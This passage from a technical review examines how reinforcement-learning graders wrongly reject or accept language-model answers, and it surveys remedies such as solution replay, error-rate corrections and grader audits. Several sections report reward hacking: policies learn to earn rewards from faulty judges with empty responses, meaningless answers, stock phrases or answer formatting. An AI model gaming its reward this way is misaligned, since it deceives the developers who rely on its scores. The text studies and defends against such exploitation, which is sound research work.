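Countdown would suit a more detailed test. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) groups all the valid solutions to a Countdown problem by their first number and operation. Researchers can use these groups to tell whether a trained model no longer starts a given kind of solution, or starts it but makes a mistake later. If wrong rejections mainly stop the model from starting, a prompt that supplies the first step might recover the lost method.

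### Graders that prefer the familiar

A grader can also reduce variety without rejecting anything, by giving familiar answers slightly higher scores. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) describes a "typicality bias" in human preference data, where people who compare responses tend to favour text that looks typical. A reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

Even a grader's small preference for answers the starting model already favors can greatly reduce diversity. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the starting model gives one a probability of 75% and the other 25%. The grader adds a bonus of 0.1 times the logarithm of each answer's starting probability, and training applies a KL penalty of strength 0.1 without dividing rewards by their standard deviation. The optimal policy's probabilities are then proportional to the squares of the starting probabilities, so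 the split becomes 90% to 10%. The chance that two sampled answers differ falls from 37.5% to 18%, although both answers may still count as correct.

Solutions can become less diverse even with a more accurate grader if the training algorithm favours common answers. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO neglected rare correct proofs in formal theorem proving, where the checker accepts any valid proof. Preserving diversity may therefore require changing the algorithm as well as improving the grader.

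### Replaying one solution per mode

d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to store the first accepted solution in each mode, up to 16 per problem, and keep training the model to reproduce them. Every stored mode gets the same weight, however often the policy finds it. This breaks the loop in which a rare solution must appear again before training can reinforce it.

The table shows results for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over the five domains. The last row gives a range because the averages differ slightly between the paper's separate comparisons.

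| Training | Problems solved within eight attempts | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.4% | 0.004 |
| Ordinary, 50% more steps | 43.4% | 0.013 |
| Ordinary, 50% more rollouts per group | 43.5% | 0.008 |
| Replay of one solution per problem | 70.7% | 0.22 |
| Replay of one solution per mode | 74.8–79.6% | 0.37 |

Replaying a single solution per problem produced most of the gain in accuracy and more than half of the gain in variety. Storing one solution per mode added the rest. The extra variety also helped when d'Aliberti and colleagues changed the task, for example by removing a colour from a Graph problem. Replay raised the chance that at least one of four correct answers still worked by about 20 percentage points in Graph, but barely changed it in MathIR.

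Replay needs a grader that distinguishes modes. An ordinary mathematics checker checks only the final answer, so it treats every derivation as the same mode and the system stores only one. Replay still helped on such problems. On a set of AMC competition problems, ordinary training lowered the share that the model solved within 32 attempts from 87.5% to 76.7%, and replay raised it to 85.0%. But replay could not ensure that the model kept both the counting and remainder solutions to the dice question.

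A mode that the grader always rejects never enters storage. But if the grader occasionally accepts it, replay could protect it strongly, because one accepted solution is enough to store. If a grader rejects each counting solution independently with 90% probability, it has about a 90% chance of accepting at least one of the first 22. If the grader rejects only unreduced fractions, the stored solution would count rolls and then reduce 12/36 to 1/3, so replay would teach the model an acceptable form of the same method.

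### Giving correct answers equal weight

Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, keeps the total positive advantage in a group the same but gives more of it to the less probable correct responses. Suppose a group has four accepted responses, and three of them are each three times as likely as the fourth. GRPO gives each response a quarter of the total. UCPO at half strength gives the least likely one 37.5% and the others about 21% each.

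On five mathematics benchmarks, UCPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@64 from 68.4% to 73.2%, with almost no change in pass@1. For a smaller model, pass@64 rose by 3.5 points but pass@1 fell by 2. Correct solutions also shared fewer equations with each other, which suggests that the reasoning varied more.

UCPO compares the probabilities of whole responses, not methods. A long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, so a wordy remainder solution could get extra weight even if that method already dominates. This may be one reason UCPO raised pairwise diversity on ModeBench by at most 0.02. Replay combined with a different update rule raised it by 0.32, but d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune UCPO for their benchmark.

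UCPO also redistributes only the advantage that accepted responses receive. If the grader wrongly rejects the least likely response in the example, that response still gets a negative advantage, and the other three share all of the positive advantage.

### Prompting for several strategies

Huang, Xu and Li's method, Mesh Learning, has another language model suggest four strategies for each training problem. The policy tries each one in a separate group of rollouts, and an extra term in the objective slows the strategies that are gaining probability fastest. On the 2026 AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best standard methods, a difference of about four of the 30 problems. Adding the strategy prompts to GRPO without the extra term left its score at 43.3%.

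The balancing term uses only responses graded correct, so it cannot support a strategy that the grader always rejects. The separate groups may still protect that strategy somewhat. If GRPO compares only rollouts that received the same suggestion, a group whose rollouts are all rejected causes no update, whereas the strategy would be penalized in a group that also contained accepted rollouts using other strategies.

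### Remedies that depend on the rejections

Wrong rejections matter more in some methods that change how training treats rejected answers. Yuan and colleagues' method gives the most weight to problems on which few rollouts pass. With their settings, the formula gives a problem a weight of 6 if none of its eight rollouts is accepted and about 2.1 if one is. The method skips problems with four or more accepted rollouts. On MATH-500, it scored 96.6% at pass@256, compared with 93.0% for GRPO, but its pass@1 was 1.9 points lower.

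When a problem has no accepted rollouts, Yuan and colleagues' method gives every rollout a reward of −1, so training makes all of them less likely. Ordinary GRPO would not update on them. The penalty could be harmful if the checker is faulty. Early in Xu and colleagues' training run, about three in ten of the apparently unsolved problems had a correct answer that the checker had rejected, and Yuan and colleagues' method would have made those answers less likely. The share would probably be lower on an ordinary dataset.

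*Anchored Policy Optimization* lowers the probability of each token in a rejected response and raises the probability of the starting model's other top choices at the same point. This can make a neglected method more likely again after a response using a different method is rejected. But the rejected token is excluded from the boost by design, so a wrongly rejected method gets no boost at the point where the solution commits to it.

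A KL penalty can preserve even a method that the grader always rejects, but its effect on performance varies widely between tasks. On PantryPlan, the strongest penalty d'Aliberti and colleagues tested gave higher pairwise diversity than replay (0.93 against 0.56) and slightly higher accuracy. On MathIR, the model trained with that penalty solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% with replay.

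## Can graders accept more correct answers without accepting wrong ones?

A second grader can recover many correct answers by checking those that the first grader rejects. In two sets of mathematics experiments, this raised accuracy by two to three points and made training 6% to 26% slower. But the second grader also accepts some wrong answers, and a policy can learn to produce them. Another approach keeps the verdicts and adjusts the training update for the grader's error rates, but this cannot restore a method that the grader always rejects.

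### How a looser grader can backfire

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, compared two mathematics checkers on 100 constructed responses, of which 40 were correct. A strict checker based on SymPy accepted only those 40. Math-Verify accepted them too, along with ten that Ray counted as incorrect, which gave the right value in a sentence but did not mark it as the final answer. Hugging Face, however, had treated rejecting similar responses as a fault when it replaced its leaderboard's checker. Whether a grader is too loose therefore depends partly on what the task requires.

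Wrong acceptances are more dangerous than wrong rejections if the policy can trigger them at will. Suppose honest attempts at a problem succeed half the time, while some trick always gets a reward. In a large group with few uses of the trick, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both about 0.5. Each use of the trick then gets an advantage of about +1, while honest attempts average about zero. Training therefore makes the trick more common.

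A trick that works only half the time would not have this advantage. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker accepted every response containing a certain word, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Judge models can accept wrong answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty responses, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. In another, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase.

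Training a judge to grade more accurately can make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare answers and used it to review a rule-based checker's rejections. Fine-tuning raised the judge's recall on those rejected answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to earn rewards with meaningless answers. The policy's best average score was 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

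The policy did not exploit the rule-based checker or the untuned version of the same judge. But the untuned judge also accepted many meaningless answers in a separate test, so it isn't necessarily safe. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to discover this fault. Rule-based checkers can have exploitable faults too, as weak code tests do.

### Rechecking only the rejected answers

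Rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so a developer can recheck only the answers the checkers reject. Special judges for code similarly recheck a program's output when it differs from the stored output.

Xu and colleagues' judge, TinyV, is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers, including artificial variations in notation and rounding. It reads the question, the answer key and the model's answer, then outputs "True" or "False". On training questions where correct answers were known to have been rejected, using TinyV raised two policies' scores by 2.6 and 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict was too slow to be practical. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

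Adding the untuned DeepSeek judge to Math-Verify improved Huang and colleagues' results on an ordinary mathematics dataset by 2.3 points, but made training take 25.7% longer, probably in part because the judge writes out its reasoning. In a separate test, about 30% of the answers that Math-Verify rejected and the judge then accepted were wrong. The combined grader's precision still stayed above 98% because Math-Verify had already accepted most correct answers.

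The trade-off is less favourable when the policy is usually wrong, because the judge then grades many wrong answers and few correct ones. Suppose a rule-based checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. A judge then accepts 80% of the correct answers that the checker rejected, but also 5% of the wrong answers. The table shows the effect on 1,000 rollouts, and its last column applies Rad and colleagues' equation for random errors.

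| Policy's accuracy | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers accepted | Change in learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 45 | −16% |
| 50% | 40 | 25 | +3% |
| 90% | 72 | 5 | +28% |

The judge raises J from 0.90 to 0.93 in every row, but it slows learning on the hardest problems. The calculation probably understates the judge's value when the checker's errors are systematic. For example, if the checker always rejects answers written as intervals, a judge that accepts the correct ones lets the policy earn a reward on problems where it would otherwise never get one.

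Proof graders sometimes recheck acceptances instead, because they tend to accept too many wrong proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. Requiring a proof to pass repeated checks catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs.

### More accurate verifiers as rewards

A much more accurate grader may add little to the accuracy of the model trained with it. *xVerify* (2025) introduced a family of models trained to judge answers to objective questions. Even the smallest, with half a billion parameters, beat every other grader in the paper's tests except GPT-4o. But Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward source raised the policy's accuracy by only 0.8 points.

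One likely reason is that policies adapt to what a checker accepts. In the same work, the policy learned to box its answers so that Math-Verify would accept them. This would leave fewer wrong rejections for a better verifier to fix.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two datasets with three different verifiers. Using a strong judge model as the verifier helped more on the dataset whose answers were harder to check. In a separate test on 168 answers, that judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the correct labels 95% of the time and Math-Verify 6%. The test included only answers on which Math-Verify had disagreed with another judge, so the 6% is not a good estimate of its usual accuracy.

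A judge can also be too inaccurate to use. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

A policy may still be able to exploit a judge that grades ordinary answers accurately. Huang and colleagues found that xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted almost none of the meaningless answers that fooled other judges. When they trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter version, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given.

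Developers can also train a judge to reject known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the grader makes each kind of error can correct for the errors during training without changing any verdicts. Cai and colleagues derived two such corrections, called backward and forward. Both assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct.

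The backward correction changes the reward. Let r be the grader's reward, 1 or 0. A correct response earns 1 − δ_FN on average and a wrong one earns δ_FP, so the difference between them is J = 1 − δ_FN − δ_FP. Subtracting δ_FP and dividing by J gives a corrected reward:

r̂ = (r − δ_FP) / J

Its average is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect grader.

The forward correction instead weights each response's contribution to the update so that the average update points in the right direction. The following weights achieve this:

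- δ_FN if the grader accepts the response
- δ_FN − 1 if the grader rejects it

For correct responses, the average weight is (1 − δ_FN)·δ_FN + δ_FN·(δ_FN − 1), which is zero whatever the false-positive rate. For wrong responses, the average is −J. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, which makes correct ones more likely. A developer needs only the false-negative rate to set the weights, because the false-positive rate affects the size of the average update but not its direction.

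The table applies both corrections to the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. El Mansouri and colleagues measured its false-negative rate at 39.2% and its false-positive rate at 2.0%, which gives a J of 0.588.

| | If accepted | If rejected | Average for correct responses | Average for wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 0.608 | 0.020 |
| Backward correction | 1.667 | −0.034 | 1 | 0 |
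| Forward correction | 0.392 | −0.608 | 0 | −0.588 |

The backward correction restores the full difference of 1 between correct and wrong responses, while the forward correction leaves it at 0.588 and so produces smaller updates. But the backward correction becomes erratic when J is small. With J = 0.1, it multiplies the difference between an accepted and a rejected response by ten, even when the verdict is wrong.

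Ordinary GRPO cancels the backward correction. Subtracting the group's mean removes the correction's constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its factor of 1/J, so the advantages are the same as without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that accurate rewards would have had. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

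With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. Random errors had weakened the reward relative to the KL penalty, and this scaling strengthens it again without changing which responses training favours. A developer could get nearly the same effect by raising the learning rate and lowering the penalty's strength, both by that factor.

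### How well the corrections work

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their correction on small models and grade-school word problems. The correction raised a Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% and a Qwen model's from 70.9% to 73.2% when they used the AceMath-7B-RM reward model and Dr. GRPO. With ordinary GRPO, the Qwen model gained 2.7 or 2.8 points, depending on the reward model.

The same paper also includes runs that corrected the reward but still divided by the usual standard deviation. By the paper's own argument, these should match uncorrected GRPO, but one scored 3.7 points lower than the uncorrected run and another scored 0.8 points higher. Differences of this size can arise by chance, so gains of two or three points may not reflect a real improvement.

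Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rule-based checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that this sample is about 10% of rejections. In a test where wrong rejections depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

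The corrections help much less when errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang trained a model on mathematics questions, half of which had wrong answer keys. Even when given the true error rates, the forward correction brought no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. They found the same with real annotation errors in database questions, where models trained with the correction were 5 to 16 points less accurate than models trained on corrected data.

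In such a dataset, the verdicts are reliable on questions with a correct key and misleading on the rest. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, and a correction that treats every verdict as equally unreliable cannot account for it. Zhang makes a similar point about code tests. Faulty tests accept the same wrong programs every time, while many methods assume that errors are random.

### Why neither correction protects a rejected method

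In the group of eight dice solutions, the checker's errors depend on the method. It rejects one of the four correct responses, the counting solution, and accepts no incorrect ones, so δ_FN = 0.25, δ_FP = 0 and J = 0.75.

The backward correction raises each accepted reward to 1/0.75 = 1.33 and leaves the rejected ones at zero. The mean reward is then 0.5, the group's true accuracy. The table shows the advantages, with the corrected ones calculated using the true standard deviation of 0.5.

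| Rollouts | Accurate grader | Faulty checker | Faulty checker with backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that use remainders | +1.00 | +1.29 | +1.67 |
| One that counts rolls | +1.00 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| Four wrong | −1.00 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

The correction restores the right penalty for wrong answers, but it also increases the penalty for the counting solution. The reward that the counting solution should have received goes to the remainder solutions. The forward correction has the same problem. It gives each remainder solution a weight of +0.25 and the counting solution −0.75, the same as a wrong answer. The weights of the four correct solutions add up to zero, but training still makes the counting solution less likely.

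Both corrections fail here because they use only the verdict, which is the same for the counting solution and the wrong answers. Measuring a separate error rate for counting solutions would not help if the checker rejects all of them, because their J would be zero and the backward correction would divide by zero. If the checker rejected only some, a separate rate could work, but the training software would have to identify which solutions use counting. Objectives that preserve diversity have a similar limit when they redistribute reward only among accepted responses.

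Cai and colleagues obtained a large gain with format-dependent errors, which is compatible with this result because a policy can become more accurate while it abandons the rejected format.

Protecting the counting solution requires changing the grader's verdict. A second judge that recognises 12/36 as equal to 1/3 can change it, and the solution then gets the same reward as the others. If a grader of proofs rejects the counting argument itself, the second judge must be able to assess that argument without requiring the expected one. TinyV could not do this because it compares only final answers.

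### Auditing a grader before and during training

The easiest improvement is usually to fix normalisation, since trailing full stops and extra spaces account for many wrong rejections. A developer can collect equivalent versions of each type of answer, along with similar but wrong answers, and run the checker on all of them after every change. If the checker starts accepting the wrong answers, the change has made it too loose. Ray ran such tests on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

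A grader's results should include how many responses it could parse. In one of Ray's tests, a validator was given 80 faulty commands to software tools, written in the JSON data format. It failed to parse any of them, so the fact that it accepted none doesn't show that it could detect the faults.

Such tests cover only variations that a developer thought of, so experts should also review a random sample of rejected responses. Suppose a grader accepts 6,000 of 10,000 responses, and experts find that 10 of 200 sampled rejections were correct. Then about 5% of the 4,000 rejected responses, or 200, are probably correct. If nearly all the accepted responses are correct too, the grader rejects about 200 of 6,200 correct responses, a false-negative rate of about 3%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 6%. Zhu and Kang calculate that even finding no errors in 100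 cases rules out only error rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The reviewers should record why the grader rejected each correct response, especially whether it was for its form or its method. A missing rule about full stops is easy to add, but accepting a method the grader rejected may require a new rubric or a different judge. Reviewing some accepted responses as well lets the reviewers estimate the false-positive rate.

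Auditing the grader once before training is not enough, because the policy's responses change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

More frequent checks can catch exploitation early enough to stop the run. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions and compared its average reward with the training grader's. The gap showed that the policy was exploiting the fine-tuned judge. But a small gap does not prove that the grader is accurate. If the policy is right half the time, a grader that rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones gives the same average reward as a perfect grader. The developer has to compare individual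 verdicts to find both kinds of error.

Using a better grader for the reward only occasionally may not undo exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using an accurate grader on every tenth step was enough to turn a lasting plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required an accurate grader on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that had earned undeserved rewards.

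Audits can also show where repairs will help most. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang found that running 16 sampled programs per task predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.

Developers should report false-positive and false-negative rates for each type of answer, because an overall rate can hide a severe fault. Suppose 90% of correct answers are plain numbers and 10% are intervals, and the grader rejects 1% of the numbers and 41% of the intervals. Its overall false-negative rate is 5%, the same as for a grader that rejects 5% of each. For proofs and other work where the grader reads the reasoning, developers should also report separate rates for each common method and for unusual ones.
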